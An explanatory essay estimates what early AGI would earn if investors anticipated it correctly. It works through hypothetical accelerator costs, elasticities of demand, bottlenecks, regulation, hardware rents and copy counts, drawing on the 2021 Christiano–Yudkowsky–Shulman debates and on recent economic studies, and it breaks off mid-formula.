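# How Much Early AGI Would Be Worth if Investors Saw It Coming

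## What is being valued and what correct anticipation assumes

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work people do. The most powerful systems imaginable are hard to value because they would change the economy so much that today's prices would be a poor guide. It is easier to ask what the first AGI systems would be worth, and how large a market they would create, if investors, chip makers and researchers all correctly anticipated their arrival and earnings. The answer bears on how AI would enter the economy, because if that value is large and foreseeable, people should be spending heavily on chips and research years before the systems earn anything.

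Early AGI means the first AI systems able to do most paid cognitive work about as well as skilled people. Cognitive work is roughly the work a person could do through a computer, such as programming, accounting, legal drafting, design, research and much of management. The word "most" allows for bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that AI cannot supply and that limit the value of what it can supply. A contract may still need a licensed lawyer's signature, and a machine part still has to be made in a workshop. The definition covers ability, not cost. A system that matched a good engineer but used a thousand dollars of computing an hour would count as early AGI, even though hardly anyone would buy its work.

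A developer produces such a system in a training run, a one-off computation that it pays for before the model earns anything. The developer can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. A copy is one running instance of the model and does the work of one worker at a time. Copies run on accelerators, which are chips built for training and running AI models.

### Where the question came from

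Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what their developers intend), raised the question in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds (how abruptly advanced AI would transform the world). He expected AI to have very large economic effects well before it became overwhelmingly powerful, with world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Part of his argument was that if a company could raise some sum to train a system that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been profitable for somebody to raise half as much, train a system that was merely transformative, and earn extraordinary profits for six months. Sensible investors would therefore invest early and in stages.

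In September 2021 Christiano debated the matter in writing with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on the economics of advanced AI, joined in. Much of the dispute was about how abrupt technical progress is, but the participants kept returning to money. Christiano and Shulman expected huge investment, with revenues that Christiano guessed would probably be in the trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes everybody can see where the profits lie, and that important technologies have often come from somewhere else. The participants gave their figures in passing, one quantity at a time, so it is hard to tell which figures depend on which.

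### The worked example

A single set of invented numbers illustrates how the steps of the calculation depend on one another. The numbers are not forecasts of chip prices, the world's stock of chips or machine wages.

| Quantity | Stipulated value |
|---|---|
| Hardware needed for one copy | 1 accelerator |
| Purchase price of an accelerator | $40,000 |
| Working life | 4 years |
| Depreciation and a 10 per cent return | about $1.60 an hour |
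| Power and hosting | $0.40 an hour |
| Cost-based rental price | $2.00 an hour |
| Accelerators available | 20 million |
| Price of the first million copies' work | $100 an hour |

The rental price is the cost of using one accelerator for an hour, including power and hosting. An accelerator that costs $40,000 and loses all its value evenly over four years, or 35,040 hours, loses about $1.14 an hour. A 10 per cent yearly return on the purchase price is $4,000, which adds about $0.46 an hour, for a total of $1.60. This is slightly generous to the owner, because a lender who charged interest only on the outstanding balance would need about $1.44. The difference roughly covers the accelerator standing idle a tenth of the time.

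Giving each copy exactly one accelerator is a simplification. In practice, developers often spread a large model over several accelerators, which together process many requests at once. The one-to-one rule makes an hour of a copy's work equal to an hour of hardware, and readers who prefer a different ratio can rescale the figures. If one accelerator could run ten copies, the hardware cost of a copy would fall to 20 cents an hour and the 20 million accelerators would support 200 million copies.

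Buying the whole stock of twenty million copies would cost $800 billion, and renting it for a year at the cost-based price would cost about $350 billion. A million copies working around the clock at $100 an hour would bring in $876 billion a year. The full stock would earn less than twenty times that amount, $17.5 trillion, because buyers would use the first copies for the most valuable work and later copies for less valuable work. How far the price falls as copies are added depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one per cent, and the table does not specify it.

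### Revenue, value added, benefit and market value

People who say AGI would be "worth trillions" may mean any of four amounts, which can differ by a factor of ten or more.

Here, yearly revenue and market size both mean what buyers spend on AGI's work in a year. For the first million copies, that is $876 billion.

Value added is revenue minus whatever the seller buys from other firms. A developer that rents a million accelerators at $2.00 an hour pays $17.5 billion a year in rent and adds about $858 billion in value. Statisticians calculate gross domestic product by summing value added across all firms, so this is the amount to look for in GDP figures. But world output need not rise by $858 billion. Suppose a law firm replaces lawyers who cost $100 an hour with AGI copies that cost the same and do the same work. AGI revenue rises immediately, but output doesn't change until the lawyers find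 other productive work.

The benefit to users is the gap between what the work is worth to them and what they pay. A buyer who would pay up to $150 for an hour of work but pays $100 gains $50, which no company's accounts record. This benefit can grow while revenue falls. If competition pushed the price down to $2.00, the same buyer would gain $148 an hour, while the revenue from a million copies would drop to $17.5 billion. Yudkowsky made a version of this point about AI coding assistants in 2021, arguing that when a market has more than one seller, the sellers may earn much less than the value they produce, and better technology may not change that.

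Market value is what investors would pay today for the assets that earn the income: shares in the developer, accelerators, chip factories and power stations. It depends on how long the income lasts and on the discount rate, the yearly rate at which investors mark down future income. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an income of $858 billion a year is worth about $780 billion if it lasts one year, $2.7 trillion if it lasts four and $8.6 trillion if it lasts for ever. An early AGI model might earn income for only a short time. Shulman said in 2021 that broadly human-level AGI would probably lead within a year to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. If so, any particular model would soon be obsolete, though the accelerators might keep earning income by running its successors.

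Each amount needs its own benchmark. The International Monetary Fund puts world output in 2026 at a little over $120 trillion at market exchange rates. The International Labour Organization estimates that labour receives about 52 per cent of output, counting the earnings of the self-employed, so world labour income is somewhat more than $60 trillion a year. World household wealth, meaning property and financial assets minus debts, is roughly $500 trillion. The wealth figure is the least certain of the three because it depends on valuations of houses and private businesses that are seldom sold. Round numbers of $120 trillion, $60 trillion and $500 trillion are precise enough for the example.

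Revenue is a yearly flow, so it should be compared with output or labour income. The $876 billion from the first million copies is 0.7 per cent of world output and 1.5 per cent of labour income. Market value is a stock, so it should be compared with wealth. Even the $8.6 trillion in the everlasting case is only 1.7 per cent of wealth. Commentators often divide a company's market value by yearly output instead, which overstates its size relative to wealth by a factor of about four, because wealth is about four times output.

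### What people would have to know

Correct anticipation is the assumption that investors, suppliers and workers hold accurate beliefs about what AGI will be worth and roughly when it will come, and act on them. They must know roughly which technical route leads to AGI, not just that AI will be big, because money spent on the wrong chips or research does not compete for the right kind. They must also be able to borrow, build and hire without regulators or lenders stopping them. Finally, there must be many of them, because a lone investor who sees AGI coming can get rich by buying chips and shares cheaply only while everyone else is wrong.

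Yudkowsky doubted the assumption that investors anticipate correctly. If they did, he argued, companies would have had mRNA vaccine factories ready before Covid-19, because somebody would already have calculated the profit from fast vaccines in a pandemic. The example gives a fair sense of how much foresight the assumption requires. We need evidence to tell how close real investors come to it, but the calculation of early AGI's value can be sound as an "if … then" statement either way.

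If everyone expects a copy's work to sell for $100 an hour, everyone orders accelerators, more copies come onto the market, and the price ends up below $100. An expectation is therefore correct only if it matches the price after people have acted on it. The 20 million accelerators in the example are the stock that exists after this ordering has happened.

Correct anticipation requires only that investors have the odds right. They do not need perfect foresight, which would mean knowing when AGI will arrive and what it will earn. Suppose that an accelerator bought today will be worth $90,000 if early AGI arrives during its working life and $40,000 if it does not, and that the true chance of arrival is one in five. Ignoring discounting, buyers with perfect foresight would pay $90,000 if AGI was coming and $40,000 if it was not, and they would never be surprised. Buyers who knew only the odds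 would pay $50,000 in either case. Each owner would then gain $40,000 almost at once if AGI arrived, and lose $10,000 if it did not.

So correct anticipation, in the uncertain sense that the estimate needs, is consistent with prices jumping suddenly when AGI appears and making fortunes for whoever happened to own the right things. The assumption excludes any purchase that well-informed people could have expected, on average, to beat the ordinary return for its risk. Accuracy is also relative to what anyone is in a position to know. Rob Bensinger, another participant in the 2021 exchanges, pointed out that prices in even a perfectly efficient market can turn out wrong because of a fact of nature that nobody has yet discovered, such as how easy some device is to build.

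Prices depend on how much investors would value a payoff as well as how likely they think it is. An investor who expects AGI to make nearly everyone rich or end in catastrophe, or who expects a government to tax away the gains, has less use for an asset that pays off in those circumstances. Such an investor might agree that the chance is one in five and still refuse to pay $50,000. Christiano allowed for this when discussing bets, saying that a bet in dollars has to account for the value of a dollar in each outcome. The example holds the discount rate at 10 per cent throughout, which is probably too simple for an event of this size because it omits this effect.

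### Who keeps the money

In the example, an hour of work sells for $100 and uses $2 of hardware. The size of the market does not determine who gets the other $98.

Suppose the developer has a lead, a period when its model has no equal on the market, and signed a contract for a million accelerators at $2.00 an hour before anyone else wanted them. It then keeps the whole difference, $858 billion a year, from which it must recover the cost of the training run. If instead several developers have equally good models and accelerators are short, each will outbid its rivals for an hour of hardware as long as it pays less than the $100 it can charge for the work, so the price of the hardware rises to nearly $100. Buyers of the work still spend $876 billion a year, but almost all of it passes through the developers to the owners of the accelerators. The owners' extra income, about $98 an hour, is a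 scarcity rent, which is income above the cost of supplying something that lasts because nobody can quickly make more. If factories eventually caught up and the developers still had to compete with one another, the price of the work would fall towards $2.00 an hour and the gain would go to the users.

Buyers who correctly anticipate AGI bid up the price of its inputs before it arrives. An accelerator bought today will still be running in three years, so its price depends partly on what buyers expect it to rent for then. At a 10 per cent discount rate, each extra dollar of hourly rent over a four-year life adds about $28,000 to what the accelerator is worth now. A buyer who expected an average rental price of $4.00 instead of $2.00 would be willing to pay more than double the $40,000 in the table. Chip makers who shared that belief would soon raise their prices and try to expand, which would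 let their own suppliers charge more too. Human AI researchers could also ask for more, at least until automated researchers (AI systems doing the same job) became good enough to replace them. In 2021 Christiano described a similar scenario, in which chip manufacturing grew very fast and buyers drove input prices to extraordinary levels. Shulman expected AI and hardware researchers to command very high wages.

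Which inputs earn such rents depends on how fast the supply of each can grow. In *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023), Shulman said that anyone who has software can copy it freely, whereas with hardware it matters how much people spend. Shulman added that spending on hardware for training large models was what had recently departed from its earlier trend. The owner of a trained model can therefore supply any number of copies at the price of the hardware, and the model is scarce only while other developers have nothing as good.

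A large total value is therefore compatible with an ordinary profit for the firm that trains the model. If rivals foresaw the same market, they will have bid for the same chips and researchers, and the firm will have paid in advance for most of what it later earns. Yudkowsky's doubts matter most here, because he thinks technical progress often depends on secrets, meaning useful facts that few people know. A developer with such a secret could lease accelerators and hire researchers at ordinary prices and keep most of the $98, because nobody else would know to bid against it.

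## Pricing the work an early AGI can do

The $100 an hour in the worked example is a human wage. Shulman reasoned from the same figure in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour, he said, many of them managers, software engineers, lawyers or doctors, and a few earn more than $1,000. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A copy doesn't sleep, take holidays or retire, so it can work all 8,760 hours in a year. At $100 an hour, that comes to $876,000, or as Shulman put it, close to a million dollars.

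A human wage is a reasonable starting point for pricing an AI's work, because an employer who can hire a person for $100 an hour will not pay much more for an AI that does the same work equally well. But multiplying a yearly wage by the number of AI copies becomes misleading when there are very many copies. Shulman calculated that if computers became as efficient as brains, the sunlight reaching Earth could power about 50,000 human brains' worth of computing for every person alive. At today's wages, that much skilled labour would cost more than $50 billion per person. World output is currently about $15,000 per person, so nobody could sell the work at anything like those wages, and the $50 billion describes only how much labour there would be.

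Even 20 million copies would work 175 billion hours a year between them, as many hours as 88 million full-time employees. A law firm might value an hour's work on a merger agreement at $100, an hour checking old leases for errors at $20, and an hour tidying its files at $2. Once copies are plentiful enough that sellers offer hours at $20 to get the lease work, the firm will pay only $20 an hour for the merger agreement too, because any copy can do both jobs. The price of every hour therefore falls to the value of the least valuable hour that anyone still buys. A developer without rivals might partly avoid this by charging some customers more than others.

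### The demand curve

A simple formula for the price is

p = 100 × N^(−1/e)

where p is the price of an hour's work in dollars, N is the number of copies in millions and e is the elasticity of demand. With one million copies the price is $100 whatever the elasticity. Each doubling of the number of copies then cuts the price by 29 per cent if e is 2, by half if e is 1, and by three-quarters if e is 0.5. Yearly revenue in billions of dollars is 876 × N^(1−1/e), so extra copies raise revenue if e is above 1 and lower it if e is below 1.

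| Elasticity of demand | Price per hour with 20 million copies | Yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $22.36 | $3.9 trillion |
| 1 | $5.00 | $0.88 trillion |
| 0.5 | $0.25 | $0.04 trillion |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the price of $0.25 an hour could not last, because power and hosting cost $0.40 an hour. Owners would switch accelerators off until the price rose to $0.40, which would leave 15.8 million copies running and more than 4 million accelerators idle. Revenue would be about $55 billion, roughly a seventieth of what it is at an elasticity of 2. Investors who had correctly anticipated such weak demand would have bought only about 7 million accelerators instead of 20 million, because at that number the price of the work just covers the full $2.00 hourly cost of the hardware.

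Even when revenue is low, the work can be worth much more to its users than they pay for it. If e is 1, buyers pay $832 billion a year for the work of the 19 million copies after the first million, but the most they would have paid for each successive hour adds up to $2.6 trillion. If e is 0.5, they pay about $50 billion for the work of those copies and would have been willing to pay about $820 billion.

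### Why demand might be elastic

Shulman's main argument for high elasticity comes from human populations. When a country's population doubles, he said, output doubles or more once people have had time to build the extra offices, machines and houses. Japan is rich despite having few natural resources per person, and some wealthy places are hundreds of times as densely populated as others. If output keeps pace with the number of workers, each worker's pay doesn't have to fall. Demand is then so elastic that the price stays near $100 however many copies there are.

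Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI, makes a similar case in his draft essay *Taking AGI Literally*. He treats AGI as extra labour in the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in which labour receives a fixed share of income, here two-thirds. Doubling the labour while buildings and machines stay the same raises output by 59 per cent (Cunningham puts the rise at a third, which is too low for this formula). The wage falls by 21 per cent, which corresponds to an elasticity of 3. At that elasticity, 20 million copies would sell their work for about $37 an hour and earn $6.5 trillion a year. As people invest in more buildings and machines, the wage recovers. Cunningham assumes that the United States starts with 100 million human-equivalent AGIs and that their number doubles every year. Output is soon doubling roughly every year too, until land, energy or minerals run short.

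Cunningham's AGI can do every task that any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. The population argument depends on this, since new people can drive, cook, nurse and lay cables as well as keep accounts. Early AGI can do only cognitive work. Cunningham answers people who worry about bottlenecks by saying that if some task still needs a human, the world does not yet have AGI. That is consistent, but his definition excludes early AGI, which would still face those bottlenecks.

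### Bottlenecks and cost disease

Arithmetic is a kind of cognitive work that computers have already made almost free. Firms and governments used to employ people to do it by hand, and computers now do billions of times as much. As Shulman pointed out, nobody earns billions of times those people's wages from it, because each extra calculation became less useful while the other things needed to put arithmetic to use stayed scarce.

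Economists call the wider pattern cost disease, or the Baumol effect. When productivity rises quickly in one industry, its products get cheaper and people may spend a smaller share of their income on them. Industries where productivity rises slowly, such as health care and education, take up more of the economy. Farming, which once employed most people, now makes up 1 or 2 per cent of US output. If cognitive work went the same way, it would be plentiful and useful, but its sellers would earn only a small part of world income.

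Shulman estimated that doubling computing has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. This corresponds to an elasticity of 1.25, which in the example gives a price of $9.10 and revenue of $1.6 trillion. He expects the increase in revenue to rise to a full doubling or more as computers become able to do a larger share of all tasks. At a full doubling, the price would not fall. The historical figure mostly describes machines that could do only a few of the things people do, so it is probably too low for early AGI, but it is hard to say by how much.

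The economist Phil Trammell interpreted the same history more pessimistically in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that under Moore's law, the value of computation halves every 18 months because people run out of uses for it so fast. But he does not expect this pattern to continue for ever. A Mongolian long ago, imagining great wealth, might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yogurt and tents they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, people invented other things to buy. Likewise, estimates of demand based on today's uses for cognitive work leave out any new uses.

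Shulman responds to cost-disease arguments by asking which task will be the bottleneck. People often name marketing, management or entrepreneurship, but humans learn to do all of these, so a system that can learn any human occupation can do them too. He recalled that several economists who objected turned out to be assuming that AI would still be unable to do many jobs. For physical work, he suggested that people could act as the hands of AI systems that saw and spoke through their phones. Output could then grow enormously before every available worker was employed this way.

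The number of copies therefore matters. The example's 20 million copies do the work of 88 million people in a world with more than three billion workers, so there would be dozens of human workers for each full-time equivalent the copies supply. Manual labour would not run short in general until there were many more copies, but narrower bottlenecks could appear much sooner. A copy that designs a new valve in an hour may wait weeks for a workshop to make it and a safety inspector to approve it, and the second valve design of the day is worth less than the first.

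Some customers may also insist that a person do the work. In the same interview, Alex Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print and offered much more if a human had made it. When the experimenters told them that 500 prints existed, bids for the human-made print fell a lot and bids for the AI-made print did not change. Imas took this as a sign that buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. Cunningham doubts that such preferences will hold back much of the economy, because people have spent 200 years replacing tailors with catalogue clothes and live musicians with recordings. Both may be right, since a patient can want a human doctor to deliver the diagnosis and not care who filled in the insurance forms.

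### Work that people already buy online

Cunningham used to argue at OpenAI that the value of artificial labour can be estimated from the market for online labour. Companies can already hire people overseas to do cognitive work over the internet, often at low wages, but this work is only a small share of the economy. That gives some reason to doubt that output would explode if such labour became free.

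He now thinks the difference lies in quality, since many people do their ordinary jobs over the internet and earn good salaries. The figures support him on how much of this work there is. Matthew Barnett wrote in 2025 for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, that about 34 per cent of the tasks in US occupations can be done remotely. He used a language model to classify the tasks in a government database. An earlier study by Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman found that people could do 37 per cent of US jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46 per cent of all wages.

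Quality may not be the whole explanation. Companies often pay a remote employee well because that employee knows the firm's customers and unwritten rules, and can be held responsible for mistakes.

A freelancer hired for an afternoon has none of that knowledge. A new copy of an early AGI would start in the same position, and its price would depend partly on how quickly firms gave it access to their records and found someone to take responsibility for its errors.

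### How growth models treat substitution

Economists measure the strength of bottlenecks with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If remote work becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to on-site work, firms raise the ratio of remote to on-site work by σ per cent. Barnett put this into a standard production function:

Y = A[αR^ρ + (1 − α)M^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, R is remote work, M is on-site work, A is general productivity and α sets the weight of remote work, which Barnett took to be 34 per cent. If σ is below 1, remote work's share of income shrinks as it becomes plentiful, as farming's did. If σ is above 1, its share grows, much as British textiles grew in importance when machines made them cheaper during the Industrial Revolution.

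The formula also links σ to the elasticity of demand, e. If s is the share of income that goes to remote work, then e = σ/(1 − s). With a share of 34 per cent, a σ of 0.5 gives an elasticity of about 0.76 and a σ of 10 gives about 15. As copies multiply, s and e both rise if σ is above 1, while if σ is below 1, s shrinks and e falls towards σ. The constant elasticity in the worked example is therefore a simplification. The equation also covers all remote work, whether done by humans or AI. While copies are few, they can find buyers by undercutting human workers, so demand for their work is more elastic than the equation implies.

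Barnett multiplied the number of remote workers by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that about half the displaced people moved to on-site work. US output roughly doubled with a cautious σ of 0.5 and grew more than tenfold with a σ of 10. Much of the gain at 0.5 comes from the people who move, since without them even unlimited remote work would raise output by only about 50%.

Barnett thought the tenfold case more likely, mainly because US output fell by only 9.2 per cent between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, when about a third of workers switched to working from home. This is weak evidence for so large a claim, because the tasks that moved online were the easiest to move and government spending supported the economy at the same time. Barnett also cites a review of 682 estimates of how easily skilled and unskilled workers replace each other. Most of the estimates are between 1 and 3, though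 the true value may be closer to 4. But they come from modest changes in the workforce. An economy might replace on-site work easily at first and then reach the tasks that nobody can do remotely, so that σ falls just when copies become abundant.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, start from the opposite assumption. They divide production into many tasks and assume that σ between tasks is below 1, which makes every task essential. If every task but one were available in infinite amounts, output would equal the amount of the remaining task. They call such tasks weak links. When they project the historical pattern of automation forward, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. When they let the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite, but not until around 2060, after machines have taken over the last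 weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this view of bottlenecks. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) found forecasts of AI's addition to yearly growth over the next decade that ranged from 0.1 to 30 per cent. There is good evidence for a low σ in the kinds of automation that economists have observed. Whether it also applies to early AGI depends on how many essential tasks the system can't do, and defining early AGI as able to do "most" cognitive work leaves that number open.

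### Regulation and unrealised gains

Law and habit can keep copies from doing work they are able to do. In 2021 Shulman and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much this would matter. Shulman went through official figures for US output by industry and listed areas where he thought regulation would not seriously block automation.

| Sector | Rough yearly size | Shulman's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | Trillions of dollars | The law already permits robotic factories, and new ones can go where governments welcome them |
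| Finance | Over $1 trillion | AI could do sales and management |
| Restaurants, groceries and hotels | About $1 trillion | AI could take orders and track stock |
| Software | Nearly $500 billion | Almost no rules cover how firms write it |
| Driving | Hundreds of billions | Regulators had been keen to allow cars as safe as human drivers |
| Warehouses and logistics | Hundreds of billions | Weak robot software was the main limit |

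Shulman added that even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice and so serve many more clients. He thought it would be enough to have large numbers of very capable chatbots selling things, coaching manual workers and doing the other jobs on his list for GDP to more than double, even with strong cost disease.

The list is better evidence about the law than about the size of early AGI's market. Manufacturing, driving and warehousing need robots as well as cognitive work. Finance and software, where early AGI could do most of the work, produced about $1.5 trillion, or 7 per cent of US output at the time, including profit and payments for equipment. Doubling GDP would therefore require AGI to expand these industries or improve many others, which again raises the question of elasticity.

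Yudkowsky did not dispute that the law allowed most of this, but he objected that people often fail to do things that are both legal and profitable. His example was that nobody had fenced off a new city for robotic cars, although the technology was nearly good enough. Shulman's survey looked to him like an "endless list of cheerfully optimistic ingredients" with no allowance for the disasters that fill real history. He also doubted that cheaper work would always lead to more sales, since Amazon could not ship ten times as much if its warehouse costs fell to a tenth.

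Shulman replied that past growth figures already include the normal amount of folly, and that AI would still be very large after a "historically typical haircut". He added that Amazon's sales had grown faster than its logistics costs had fallen, and that it still had much of the market left to win. This fairly answers the charge that he had ignored human failings, but past growth is a poor guide to how big the haircut would be for a technology that arrived within a few years.

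The haircut's effect on revenue depends on how elastic demand is. Suppose that law, caution and inertia rule out three-quarters of the uses at every price, so that all 20 million copies have to be employed in the remaining quarter. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls from $22.36 to $11.18 and revenue halves, to just under $2 trillion. With an elasticity of 1, revenue falls by three-quarters, to $219 billion. Revenue falls less when demand is more elastic because copies shut out of one job can move to another without lowering the price there as much.

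Cunningham argues that slow adoption cannot hold back AGI's economic effect for long. Suppose the economy closes only about 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a rate at which it would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. If potential output doubles every year, after five years it is 32 times its starting level, and closing 3.5 per cent of the gap adds more than the entire original output. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that potential output doubles every year. Bottlenecks might prevent that with early AGI, and slow adoption would then matter much more.

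### What buyers pay now

Nobody has measured the elasticity of demand for the kind of work an early AGI could do. Imas told Patel that economists lack data on consumers' elasticities of demand in general, and called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect it. The nearest substitute is data from the market for current AI.

That market is growing fast from a small base. In Excess Returns' *Azeem Azhar on Where AI Value Will Accrue*, the analyst Azeem Azhar estimated that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, which is an eighth of what the first million copies earn in the example. US firms told the Atlanta Fed (2026) that they spent $1,358 per employee on AI in 2025 and expected to spend $2,068 per employee in 2026, or about $280 billion in total. AI already replaces some paid human work. In an August 2026 survey on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of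 AI* page, one in five US workers said that AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

Developers usually charge by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 had fallen about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price customers paid per token hardly changed, because they moved to better models as they came out. Similarly, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range models, but showed no clear decline for the most advanced models. Buyers evidently value better work enough to give up most of what they could have saved by staying with older models.

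Demirer and colleagues estimated how usage responds to price using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies there often sell the same open model, meaning one that anybody may run, at different prices. The researchers compared sellers of the same model on the same day, to hold quality constant, and found that a 1 per cent lower price went with about 1.1 per cent more usage. Some of the extra usage came from rival sellers, and some came from OpenRouter's own software, which steers requests towards cheaper sellers. Demand for AI as a whole must therefore be less elastic than this in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on the same marketplace, also found inelastic demand overall, with some signs that very cheap, fast models led people to use AI for many more tasks.

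Usage has responded far more over longer periods. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that the quality-adjusted price of AI on OpenRouter fell by about 70 per cent a year, while the marketplace's revenue grew about twelvefold in a typical year. This implies that customers bought about forty times as much quality-adjusted AI each year as the year before. If the price cuts had caused all of that growth, the elasticity would be about 3.

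The true figure is almost certainly lower. Many customers were just discovering AI, and better models could do jobs that earlier ones could not do at any price. OpenRouter also grew faster than the largest developers, so some of its growth probably came from customers switching from other ways of buying AI. A token is also not a fixed amount of work, so its price can fall without an equal fall in the cost of a finished job.

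## Pricing the hardware it runs on

With 20 million copies at work and an elasticity of demand of 2, an hour of a copy's work sells for $22.36, while an hour on an accelerator costs $2.00 to provide. The rent a developer pays for the accelerator usually falls between those figures. It depends mainly on how hard developers compete for accelerators and how quickly manufacturers can make more. The price of the work depends on the number of copies, so the calculation starts by counting them.

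### How many copies the world's hardware could run

The estimated number of copies is the world's total computing capacity multiplied by the share available for running the model, divided by the computation one copy needs.

Analysts usually measure capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates it at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026. Epoch estimates such totals from earnings reports, analysts and press coverage, and most of the ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. It estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, so about 10 million of the 15 million were new that year. Epoch also found that additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If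 they did so again in 2026, the stock would reach about 40 million by the end of the year.

The share available for running models is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that the leading developers devote about 60 per cent of their computing to research and training, and he expects that share to grow. But most of the world's accelerators are outside those developers, and BCG, a consultancy, cites a finding that some companies use as little as 5 per cent of the capacity they own or rent. A high enough rent would bring many of the idle accelerators into use. Half of 40 million is a reasonable starting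 figure, and it matches the 20 million in the worked example.

Estimates differ most over how much computation each copy of an AGI needs. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI could do on the hardware it used to serve customers, equivalent to about 480,000 H100s and producing some 19 trillion tokens a day. People think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 30,000 tokens an hour. But on software tasks that take a person an hour, GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. Other researchers instead divide the available computation by 10^15 operations a second, a common estimate of the human brain's computing speed.

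The table converts these benchmarks into copies that work around the clock, assuming that all the hardware performs as OpenAI's did.

| Benchmark for one human worker | Copies per H100-equivalent | Copies on 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Brain: 10^15 operations a second | 0.24 | 5 million |
| 1 million tokens per hour of work | 1.6 | 33 million |
| 100,000 tokens per hour of work | 16 | 330 million |
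| Speed of thought: 30,000 tokens an hour | 55 | 1.1 billion |

The brain benchmark gives so few copies because it implies about 10^14 operations for each token's worth of thought, while GPT-5 probably needs only 1 to 6 × 10^11 per token. Either a GPT-5 token is worth much less than a token of human thought, or the brain does a lot of computing that office work doesn't require. Epoch combined the token methods into a middle estimate of 7 million workers on OpenAI's hardware alone, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Epoch counts eight hours of work a day as one worker, so 7 million workers equal about 2.3 million copies running around the clock.

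Forecasters who expected huge numbers of copies often set a low benchmark for one person's thinking. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thought there might be 100 million human-equivalents soon after AGI, used 100 tokens a minute, or only 6,000 an hour. By contrast, *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) found only 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. Each works 40 hours a week, so together they equal about 1.6 million copies running nonstop. One of the paper's methods divides AI companies' revenue by the cost of each worker, which measures how much work customers were paying for rather than how much the hardware could do.

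Two rougher estimates are close to the example's rule of one copy per accelerator. *Compute as People*, by caseymilkweed, estimates that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do, which implies two copies per accelerator. Dwarkesh Patel guessed that a gigawatt of computing could support a million white-collar workers. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 held about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so his guess implies about one worker per H100-equivalent.

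All the token estimates describe work that existing models can do. An early AGI might manage harder jobs only by reasoning at great length, and a single copy could then need many accelerators. Running it would probably become cheaper over time. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Accelerators' performance per dollar doubles only about every two and a half years, so most of the saving must have come from better models and software, or from sellers accepting lower margins. Counting operations may also miss improvements in memory and in the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

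### What developers would pay when chips are short

When several developers have equally good models and nobody can quickly add to the 20 million accelerators, the developers bid the rent up to about $22.36, less their other running costs. The bidding doesn't raise the price of the work, because developers are still selling the work of the same 20 million copies to the same customers.

At that rent, an owner pays $0.40 an hour for power and hosting and keeps $21.96. The owner of a $40,000 accelerator then recovers its price in 1,821 hours, or about 76 days.

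| Elasticity of demand | Short-run rent per hour | Time to repay $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $22.36 | 76 days |
| 1.25 | $9.10 | 192 days |
| 1 | $5.00 | 362 days |
| 0.5 | $0.40 | Never |

At an elasticity of 0.5, some accelerators stand idle, so the rent covers only power and hosting. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) argues more generally that a fixed stock of computing hardware earns a lasting rent only if buyers want all the work it can do.

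The number of copies per accelerator also affects the rent, sometimes in a surprising direction. If each accelerator runs k copies and there are H million accelerators, the rent is

r = k × 100 × (kH)^(−1/e)

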